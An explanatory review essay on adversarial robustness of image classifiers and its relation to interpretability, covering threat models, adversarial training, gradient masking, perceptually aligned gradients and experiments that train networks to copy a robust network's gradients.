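# Interpretability and adversarial robustness: do features that people can understand make a model harder to attack?

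## What adversarial vulnerability and interpretability mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although the correct answer has not changed. In the textbook case, an attacker shifts the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small for a viewer to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the picture "cat" now labels it "dog". Interpretability is the effort to describe what goes on inside such models in terms people can follow.

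Image classifiers trained to withstand attack often look easier to understand than ordinary ones. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) wrote that recent studies suggested this but that it had yet to be confirmed. The observation raises the hope that a model built from features people can understand would be harder to attack. Both "features people can understand" and "harder to attack" first need precise definitions.

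### Attackers and their limits

An adversarial example for a classifier f is an input x + δ, where x is an original input with correct label y, the change δ is no larger than some limit ε, and f(x + δ) ≠ y. There are several ways to measure the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel, but each only a little. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

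Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a test set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The usual limits there are 8/255 for L∞, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of a digital image, and 0.5 for L2. The two limits allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces a change of L2 length about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit.

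A distance limit is one part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, how much they may change it, and what they know about the model and its defences. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any error or one particular wrong label. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They concede that few real attackers would respect a pixel limit, but argue that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

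The convention doesn't carry over to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, so image researchers needed a limit on how far the altered input could differ from the original. A harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the prompt was, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Robustness results on images and on chatbots therefore measure different quantities.

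### Finding the worst input, and training against it

The main tool for finding adversarial examples is the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's score changes as each part of the input changes. A gradient-based attack uses it to estimate which small changes will raise the model's error most. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, changing every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and kept reaching nearly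 the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the stated limit. A stronger attack can only lower this figure, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its own training inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

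minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even on the worst permitted input. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulates the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. Robustness has improved, though with lower accuracy on unaltered images, but changes that viewers would barely see still turn a right answer into a wrong one on about 18% of the test set.

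Flaws in the models may not explain all of that gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people. The distance limit is meant to ensure that the correct answer doesn't change, but it failed to do so for those images.

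### Why resisting noise is not resisting attack

A model that withstands random noise can still be fooled by an equally small adversarial change. A linear score shows why. Suppose the score is s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where d is the number of inputs and every weight has the same absolute value m, and the model changes its answer when s falls far enough.

When random noise moves each input by +ε or −ε, independently and with equal probability, the contributions to s mostly cancel. The average change in s is zero, and the typical size of the change (its standard deviation) is ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²), which is ε times the L2 norm of the weights, or εm√d.

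If an attacker chooses the signs, each input still moves by ε, but always in the direction that lowers s. None of the changes cancel, so s falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights, or εmd. This is √d times the earlier change. For a 32-by-32 colour image, d is 3,072, so the attacker's change is about 55 times larger.

Suppose each weight has size 0.01, ε is 8/255, and the model's answer flips if s drops by 0.5. Random noise typically moves s by about 0.017, so a flip would require a change of nearly 29 standard deviations, which for practical purposes never happens. An attacker can move s by 0.96, so they need only about half of the allowed change per pixel to flip the answer. A tester who tried a million noisy copies of the image would find no failures, but couldn't conclude anything about attacks from that result.

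Choosing the signs helps the attacker most when all the weights are equal. If a single weight determined the whole score, the two norms would be equal, and a randomly chosen sign would work just as well half the time. In general, the ratio of the norms lies between 1 and √d, and it is large when a decision depends on many small contributions.

Deep networks are not linear, but they behave enough like linear models for the same arithmetic to apply. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that noise in a random direction must be about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial change to flip a linear classifier's answer. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the input. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input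 Dimension*, replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They showed that, to a first approximation, an L∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of that gradient, and that this norm grows as √d for common networks before training.

Goodfellow and colleagues had run what amounts to a direct test, on a network that reads handwritten digits. With ordinary training its error rate under their one-step attack was 89.4%. Training on images with random ±ε noise in every pixel left it at 86.2%. Training on adversarial examples of the same size brought it down to 17.9%. (The one-step attack is weak by later standards, so the last figure flatters the model, but the comparison with noise stands.)

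### Defences that only hide the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can appear to work by making the gradient useless. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attacks fail to find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced it to several causes: steps that have no usable derivative, randomness that makes each gradient a poor estimate, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year and found that seven depended on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part by approximating the missing gradients or averaging over the randomness.

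Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary classifiers for voting data that became so confident after training that floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision, rounded their gradients to exactly zero. A standard attack could have made these models look robust, although nobody had designed them as defences.

Gradient masking has several warning signs. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, an attack without gradients may beat one that uses them, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. It is also a warning sign if allowing larger perturbations does not help the attacker, or if an attacker with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had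 begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that there was no masking, even though some cases of masking show none of them.

Meaningful evidence of robustness comes from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares two defences that pass each image through a learned compressor before classifying it. One, called Hyperprior, did well against attacks that followed the gradient through the defence, but its robust accuracy collapsed when the attacker used a substitute gradient or none. The other, CRDR HR, held up against all of these attacks. The attack with true gradients was the strongest or close to it, as one expects when the gradient is a reliable guide for the attacker, though this pattern was less clear at twice the usual perturbation limit. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited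 use, and this applies equally to defences promoted as understandable to people.

### Four things called interpretability

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms humans can understand. This definition covers at least four different things in this debate, and a model may have one without the others.

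In one sense of interpretability, a model is interpretable if people can recognize what its gradients show. The input gradient of an image classifier can be displayed as a picture. For ordinary networks this picture usually looks like static, but for some it resembles the object or class concerned, and researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. In the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, first-order vulnerability depends on the size of the gradient. Shuffling the pixels of a gradient picture makes it unrecognizable but leaves its size, as measured by the L1 norm, unchanged. Any connection between how a gradient looks and how robust the model is must therefore come from how training produces gradients.

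A monosemantic neuron responds to a single kind of thing, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds. One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Räuker and colleagues consider polysemantic neurons a hazard because interpretations of them are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and because other researchers have exploited them for attacks. A common response is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's activations (the numbers its neurons produce for a given input) using a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning.

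A third sense concerns matching concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "striped", to something inside the model. The simplest tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) describe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. It is a separate linear classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations, without changing the model. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations the two sets produced. They used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept direction for "striped". This let them measure how fast the model's "zebra" score rises as the activations move in that direction.

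A successful probe shows that information about stripes is present in the model, while the rate of change shows whether the zebra score is sensitive to it. Neither method is foolproof, because any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeated the procedure 500 times with fresh random pictures and kept only concepts with consistent results. Researchers use both methods to find concepts in a finished model, whereas a concept bottleneck model is built to compute its answer from named concepts alone.

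The last sense is an explanation added afterwards, such as a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. In *Interpretable Deep Learning*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) argue that this should be kept separate from the other senses, because interpretability is a property of the model, whereas an explanation is the output of a second algorithm that may not be faithful to the model. They cite a test in which a few explanation methods kept producing the same pictures after researchers randomly scrambled a model's parameters. Such a heat map could look sensible but carry no information about how the model can fail.

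### Three claims, and an inference that does not hold

Put the two vocabularies together and "interpretability helps with robustness" splits into three claims, which need different evidence.

The first claim is that interpretability predicts vulnerability: a researcher can look at a model's features and tell which models, classes or inputs will be easy to attack. A reliable correlation on new cases would establish this, even if changing the features did not affect vulnerability. The second claim, that interpretability reduces vulnerability, is causal and much stronger. To support it, a researcher would need to compare two models that differ only in how understandable their features are, and find that the one with more understandable features has higher robust accuracy under an adaptive attack. The third claim is that interpretability helps detect attacks. The model may be as easy to fool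 as ever, but a monitor that reads its concepts flags cases where they do not fit the answer. Testing this means measuring the share of attacks caught, the number of false alarms, and what happens when the attacker knows about the monitor and tries to fool both it and the model.

The observation that robust models look interpretable establishes none of these. To conclude that interpretability makes models harder to attack, we would need evidence about interpretable models, which are a different and much larger group. Adversarial training might produce both properties without either causing the other. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that their adversarially trained network had more localised and interpretable weights, but they had trained it to resist attack, and the interpretable weights were a by-product.

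Their work also contains an early counterexample to the idea that an interpretable model is hard to attack. They trained a logistic regression, a linear score like the one worked through above, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Such a model is about as easy to inspect as a model can be, since anyone can read off what each pixel contributes. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% under attack, even though the changes were limited enough that people could still read the digits easily. Someone defending the idea could fairly reply that this model was transparent but not intuitive, because the pattern that defeated it did not look to people like anything to do with 3s or 7s.

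*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found severe gradient masking in a defence whose gradients were strongly aligned with human perception. The defence, also from 2024, combines a network's predictions at several noisy resolutions and several depths. When an attack with no limit on the size of its changes started from a blank image and targeted "cat", it produced cat-like features. This looked like evidence against masking, because the gradients were evidently guiding the attack. But on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the paper's adaptive attack cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% at the usual limit of 8/255. Some of the changes that broke the defence were recognisable, such as dog-like features laid over a cat, and others were not.

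## Why robust image classifiers have gradients that look like objects

Adversarial training trains a network to classify attacked images correctly. Its objective has no term for how the network's gradients look to a person, yet the training makes them look something like a sketch of the object. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the photographs in ImageNet into a few broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". For each test image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and displayed it as a picture. The only processing they did for the photographs was to clip extreme values and rescale the rest to a visible range. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the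 adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people would pick out.

They judged this by eye, without a score or a panel of viewers, and called their experiments "only exploratory". But they showed ten randomly chosen images per data set, which makes it less likely that they picked flattering cases.

In a second experiment, Tsipras and colleagues let the attack make changes far larger than the limit used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained the robust network against L2 changes of length up to 1, then allowed changes of length up to 40. The attack on the ordinary network produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original image, while the attack on the robust network produced features of another class, and people could often mistake the result for a member of that class. Changes this large can alter the correct answer, so the results are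 not strictly adversarial examples, but they show which visible patterns change the network's score. Tsipras and colleagues also took them as evidence against gradient masking. That argument looks weaker now that Zhang and colleagues have found severe masking in a defence with gradients that look meaningful to people.

One explanation is that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too will depend on features closer to the ones people use. I think this explanation is incomplete, because a network could ignore every tiny change and still rely on large, visible patterns that no person would use.

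### Inside the network

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in the layer just before the final decision. They call this layer's activations the network's representation of an image. They took two unrelated photographs and changed the pixels of one (the source) until its representation in ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, matched that of the other (the target).

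In an ordinary network, it was easy to alter a source image so that its last-layer representation nearly matched that of a target image, even though the two still looked unrelated to a viewer. In an adversarially trained network, the source had to turn into something resembling the target before the representations matched. This worked even for target photographs from classes absent from the training data. Measurements of how close the representations could get for a given amount of pixel change showed that the robust network needed changes much larger than the limit used in its training, so the effect extends well beyond the small region that training covers directly.

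They then changed images to raise the activation of one unit at a time. In the robust network this produced recognisable patterns, and each unit gave the same pattern from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also showed that pattern. They could add stripes to a photograph by slightly raising the activation of a chosen unit. In ordinary networks, the method mostly produced meaningless pictures. Researchers can improve these pictures with extra rules that favour natural-looking images, but then it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the rules.

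Apart from the distance measurements, this evidence again relies on the researchers' own visual judgement. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) comes closer to a test against human judgement, because it uses people's choices of which of two images is more similar to a reference image. The models are versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with text, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. After adversarial fine-tuning at an L∞ limit of 4/255, every robust model agreed with people's choices more often than its original did, before any training on such choices. This supports the claim about representations, though similarity judgements don't measure how a gradient looks.

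### The same pictures without adversarial training

All of this could still be a peculiarity of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, checked with a quite different defence, randomized smoothing. It replaces a network's scores for an image with their average over many noisy copies:

smoothed score(x) = average of f(x + noise)

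The noise added to each pixel value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images overlap almost completely, so the averaged scores can change only slowly as the image changes. We can use these scores to calculate an L2 distance within which no attack changes the answer.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that resisting noise is different from resisting attack, because the noise here is far larger than the attack. For a 224-by-224 colour image and σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an L2 length of about 194, compared with a training limit of 1 in the Restricted ImageNet experiments above.

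Kaur and colleagues used a smoothed ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise but no attacked images. They repeated the test with changes of length 40, this time aiming at a chosen class. The ordinary network again yielded noisy copies, while the smoothed network, like an adversarially trained one, yielded images that resembled the chosen class. The objects often lacked overall coherence, and one synthesised "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. At σ = 0.25 the attack scattered bits of the target class across the image, while at σ = 1.0 it tended to produce a single object. More smoothing makes a network more robust and less accurate, so the images became more coherent as robustness rose.

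The result shows that training on attacked images is not the only cause, and makes robustness itself a more likely one. But the gradient of a smoothed network is by definition an average of the gradients at noisy copies of the image (the experiment used 20 at a time). Researchers had already found that such averaging makes the gradient pictures of ordinary networks sharper, so some of the effect may come directly from the averaging.

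Penalizing input gradients can make a model robust without using attacked images or averaging. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin transformer, a modern image network, on unaltered ImageNet photographs with a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 4/255, the model was 51.6% accurate, compared with about 56% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training.

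They also computed the correlation between gradient strength and edge strength at each pixel, so that the comparison didn't rely on judgement by eye. The correlation was about −0.45 for the ordinary network, whose gradients were strongest in flat regions, and about +0.56 for both robust networks. The penalty shifted gradients toward the edges even though it only makes them smaller and has no term for where in the image they should fall.

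### Robustness and alignment in a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, robustness and alignment with the image are the same quantity. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) starts from a classifier whose answer depends only on the sign of the score ⟨x, w⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The paper defines the classifier's robustness at x as the L2 length of the smallest change that flips the answer, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary.

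A change δ moves the score by ⟨δ, w⟩. To flip the answer, it has to move the score by at least |⟨x, w⟩| in the right direction. Among all changes of a given length, the one parallel to w moves the score most, by its own length times ‖w‖. So the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length

distance = |⟨x, w⟩| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between x and w. The input gradient of a linear score is w itself, so cos θ measures how closely the gradient matches the image. If the size of the input is fixed, the distance can grow only if the gradient turns towards the image (or towards its exact negative).

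The input x = (3, 4) has length 5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) have norm 1 and point in the same direction as x. Their inner product with x is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the distance is 5, the largest possible. The weights (1, 0) also have norm 1 but don't use the second number. Their inner product with x is 3, so the distance is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling the weights would double both the inner product and the norm, so the distance would stay the same.

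This distance does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier can be very robust by this definition and still be wrong. The formula also applies only when changes are measured with the L2 norm. Against an L∞ attacker, the norm in the denominator becomes the L1 norm. The two sets of weights then have distances of about 3.6 and 3, while the weights (0, 1) have a distance of 4, even though they match x less well than (0.6, 0.8) does. For a single input, the linear classifier that best resists L∞ attacks puts all its weight on the input's largest component. Yet the networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested against L∞ attacks had gradients that resembled the whole image, so something else must explain the resemblance in deep networks.

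### Where non-linearity weakens the link

Even adding a constant to the score weakens the connection between alignment and distance to the boundary. With the weights (1, 0) and a constant of 7, the input (3, 4) has a score of 10 and lies at distance 10 from the boundary. What Etmann and colleagues call the alignment, the inner product of the input and the weights divided by the norm of the weights, is still 3. Close to any one image, the score of many deep networks is also a linear function plus a constant, and both change from one region of input space to the next.

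Having many classes causes another mismatch. The distance to the boundary depends on the difference between the gradient of the winning class and that of its closest rival, but the picture people look at usually shows the winner's gradient alone. Etmann and colleagues combine these effects in an inequality:

estimated distance ≤ alignment + ‖x‖ · (gap between the two gradient directions) + constant part

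The estimated distance treats the network as linear near the image, and the constant part is divided by the size of the gradient. When the two added terms are small, a robust network must have high alignment. High alignment does not guarantee a large distance, because the inequality doesn't hold in reverse.

Using the gradient of a single class score has another problem. Adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves the predicted probabilities, loss and accuracy unchanged, but can change the gradient of each score to anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) credits Srinivas and Fleuret with showing in 2021 that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily in this way, and describes robust classifiers as resistant to it. I don't see how they could be, at least for a function shared by all classes, because adding it also leaves the probabilities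 on attacked images unchanged. Gradients of the loss, which Tsipras and colleagues displayed, don't have this problem, and neither do gradients of the difference between two scores.

To test how well the linear result holds in practice, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times, with gradient penalties of increasing strength. They estimated distances by attacking 1,000 images per network in three ways. The median alignment rose with the median distance on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

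On MNIST, individual images further from the decision boundary, which are harder to attack, also had better-aligned gradients. On ImageNet, there was no visible correlation across images, although alignment helped identify which network was more robust.

They attribute the difference to how linear the networks are. As the ImageNet networks became more robust, the linear part's share of a simpler version of the bound grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. On MNIST, the share started very high but fell, and the networks became markedly less linear at about the point where alignment levelled off.

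Alignment is also an imperfect measure of whether people can understand a gradient. Background pixels in MNIST images are zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to the inner product, even if the network uses the absence of a stroke as evidence for a digit. Changing the colour scale of the images also changes the alignment.

### Gradients that stay among plausible images

A gradient could be informative to a viewer without copying the image, so *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) compares gradients with the ways real images vary. Almost all possible combinations of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image look like static. Real photographs lie on a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a photograph of a bird, such as turning the bird's head or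 dimming the light, keep the image on this surface, but adding static moves it off.

Any small change splits into a part along the surface (on-manifold) and a part at right angles to it (off-manifold). The gradient g splits in the same way. A small change u moves the score by about ⟨g, u⟩, so off-manifold noise affects the score only through the off-manifold part of the gradient. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, with standard deviation σ, the average squared change in the score is σ²‖g‖². The off-manifold part of the noise contributes σ²‖g_off‖² of this. Dividing one by the other gives

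off-manifold share of the sensitivity = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The left side describes how the network reacts to noise, and the right side describes where its gradient points. For very small noise they are equal, so a network that is insensitive to off-manifold noise must have a gradient that lies almost along the manifold.

Suppose the surface runs horizontally and the gradient is (1, 3). The off-manifold share is then 9/10, and the gradient looks mostly like static when viewed as a picture. If training reduces the vertical part from 3 to 0.2, the share drops to about 4%. The gradient now points from one plausible image towards another, so for a bird classifier, following it makes the picture more or less like a bird. With larger noise, the equality also depends on how strongly the surface curves.

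An ideal classifier, called Bayes-optimal, outputs the true probability of each class for any image. Suppose photographs show cats and dogs against backgrounds that have nothing to do with the label. Changing the background doesn't change the probability of "cat", so the ideal classifier's gradient is zero at the background pixels. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal and the rest the distractor, and prove that the ideal classifier's gradients lie along the directions in which the signal varies. (The true probabilities are undefined away from the data manifold, so they work with a version of the data blurred by noise.) They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie along these directions.

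Robust training may bring a real network closer to this ideal by reducing off-manifold sensitivity first. Robustness penalties apply equally to directions on and off the manifold, but the ordinary classification loss does not. A network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell cats from dogs, so reducing it raises the classification loss. Reducing off-manifold sensitivity doesn't raise this loss during training, because all the training images lie on the manifold. This argument assumes that the two kinds of sensitivity can be adjusted separately in deep networks, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this step.

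Their experiments fit the account well. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and other robust methods, each at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They measured perceptual alignment by comparing each classifier's gradient with the direction in which a separate image generator would change the picture to make it more probable. For this comparison they used LPIPS, a similarity measure that is based on another network's activations and that earlier work had found to match human perception well.

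With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the data manifold than to noise on it, and their gradients looked like static. Srinivas and colleagues call this weak robustness. As they strengthened the training, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Networks in this middle range were still accurate, and their gradients looked most like objects. The paper calls them Bayes-aligned because their sensitivity matches that of the ideal classifier. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients stopped looking like objects. This is excessive robustness, where the network does not respond to changes that bear on the answer.

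A separate test of the claim about signal and distractor used MNIST images with a letter "A" added as the distractor, and noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

I think this is the best explanation, because it covers all the training methods and predicts the eventual loss of accuracy. It would explain why the gradients in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' work moved to the edges when only their size was penalized. The main weakness is the measurements, because the surface, the reference direction and the similarity score all come from other networks, and no one asked people what they saw.

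### Does alignment rise steadily with robustness?

On CIFAR-10, alignment rises as robust training gets stronger, peaks at an intermediate strength and then falls. Srinivas and colleagues found the same decline on a 64-by-64 version of ImageNet when training was too strong. Etmann and colleagues saw a steady rise on full-size ImageNet, which is compatible with this pattern if their penalties were never strong enough to pass the peak.

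"Robustness" here means insensitivity, which differs from robust accuracy. A network that gave the same answer to every CIFAR-10 image would be perfectly insensitive, with a gradient of zero, but only 10% accurate. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images, so it must also fall when training pushes insensitivity too far. Alignment might therefore follow robust accuracy more closely than it follows insensitivity.

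The ImageNet transformers suggest that it doesn't follow robust accuracy very closely either. The correlation between gradients and image edges clearly separated ordinary networks from robust ones, but it was of little use for ranking the robust ones. Two robust networks had almost exactly the same correlation, although their robust accuracies were 51.6% and about 56%. A third, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained directly for edge-like gradients, had a higher correlation on one of their two measures (+0.61) but a robust accuracy of only 35%.

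### Tests on larger models

A finer measure ranks models better. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, tested 38 models, including vision-language models that match images with text and larger ones that answer questions about images. Their method reduces the gradient to little more than its signs, finds the edges in the result, and measures how well they match the edges in the original image. It needs about ten unlabelled images, which can be faces or places unrelated to the model's task.

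They compared the resulting ranking with one from a 50-step gradient attack. On average the two agreed on about 84% of pairs of models, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was about 96% for classifiers tested against L2 attacks and 87% for those tested against L∞ attacks. It fell to between 77% and 80% for the models that match images with text, and to between 70% and 76% for those that answer questions. (There were only five models in the last group, so a single misplaced model can change that figure a lot.)

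Wang and colleagues also shuffled the gradient's values to random positions to check whether its size alone could explain this. Average agreement fell from 84% to 62%, so the positions of the values in the image carry information about robustness that the values alone do not.

The method was less reliable for vision transformers, whose gradients tend to break up into patches. Its ranking of one CLIP model also differed persistently from the attack's: the model came first of seven under attack but usually fifth by alignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that this model may have properties the attack doesn't capture, and they regard a general theory of the link as an open problem. Until there is one, I would trust the attack in such cases to measure robustness within its stated limit. A defence like the one Zhang and colleagues broke might well get a high alignment score.

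Some recent work builds on the off-manifold account. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find plausible changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. But *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests that the resemblance to natural images is shallow. It compares the main directions in which natural images vary with those of a model's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the model assigns to a class. The overlap was no greater than chance for ordinary models and only slightly greater for the most robust ones.

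Both findings can be true, because Srinivas and colleagues measured gradients at real photographs, while the perceptual manifold also includes inputs that look nothing like a photograph. A robust classifier's gradient may well look like a bird when the input is a picture of a bird, but the same classifier can still label as "bird" a vast range of images that no person would see a bird in.

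## Whether training for understandable gradients makes a classifier robust

Robust training tends to give a network gradients that resemble objects. If the reverse were also true, developers could make a network robust by training it to have recognisable gradients. Several groups have tried this, and most of their networks were much harder to fool than ordinary ones. It is less clear which property of the gradients was responsible. Training for recognisable gradients can also make them smaller or smoother, and either change can raise robust accuracy whether or not the gradients are recognisable.

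### Copying the gradients of a robust network

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, started with an adversarially trained network. For every training image, they recorded the gradient of its score for the correct class. They averaged this over 50 noisy copies of the image and set the values near the mean to zero, which left a cleaner picture. Then they trained a second network on unaltered images, with a loss that rewards it for reproducing these pictures:

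loss = classification loss − λ₁ · cos(g, target) + λ₂ · ‖g‖

Here g is the second network's gradient for the correct class, the cosine measures how closely g matches the target's direction, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two extra terms. The last term penalises the size of g, so the method is designed to change the gradient's appearance and size together.

They ran several comparisons to separate the two. One network had targets from an ordinary network. Another had the robust network's pictures with all the pixels shuffled, and a third had a penalty on gradient size but no target. The attack was projected gradient descent with 40 steps and three restarts. On CIFAR-10, with a teacher trained against L2 changes of up to 80/255, the percentages of correct answers were:

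| Training | Unaltered | L2, 80/255 | L∞, 4/255 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.4 | 53.8 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| Shuffled targets | 85.7 | 58.2 | 29.2 | 1.9 |
| Size penalty only | 85.4 | 59.0 | 32.3 | 2.5 |
| Targets from the robust network | 85.7 | 63.7 | 46.6 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 75.1 | 59.4 | 25.4 |

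Shuffled targets produced almost 90% of the gain against the L2 attack, about 60% of it at 4/255, and very little of it at 8/255. The recognisable targets therefore mattered most under heavy attack. The network that learned from them was still 11 to 13 points behind adversarial training against all three attacks, and it was less accurate on unaltered images. With a teacher trained against L2 changes of up to 320/255, the gap grew from about 5 points at an L2 limit of 80/255 to 46 points at 320/255, where adversarial training reached 58.3% accuracy and the network trained to copy the teacher's gradients reached 12.4%.

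Shuffling is an imperfect control. It keeps the mean and spread of the pixel values but turns a smooth picture into static, which is hard for a network to match. As Noack and colleagues increased the share of shuffled pixels from 10% to 100% on MNIST, the networks aligned less with their targets. The fully shuffled case therefore tests a network that has failed to align with anything. A better control would use targets that are just as smooth and easy to learn but mean nothing to people.

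Noack and colleagues anticipated the objection about gradient size. The network with only a size penalty had smaller gradients than the one with recognisable targets, yet it was less robust. In the shuffling experiment, gradients shrank as robust accuracy fell. These results make it hard to believe that size explains all of the robustness, but they aren't conclusive, because raw size can mislead. Dividing every class score by ten makes the gradients ten times smaller without changing any of the classifier's answers, whether or not it is under attack. The useful measure is the gradient's size relative to the correct class's lead over the other classes, which Noack and colleagues did not report.

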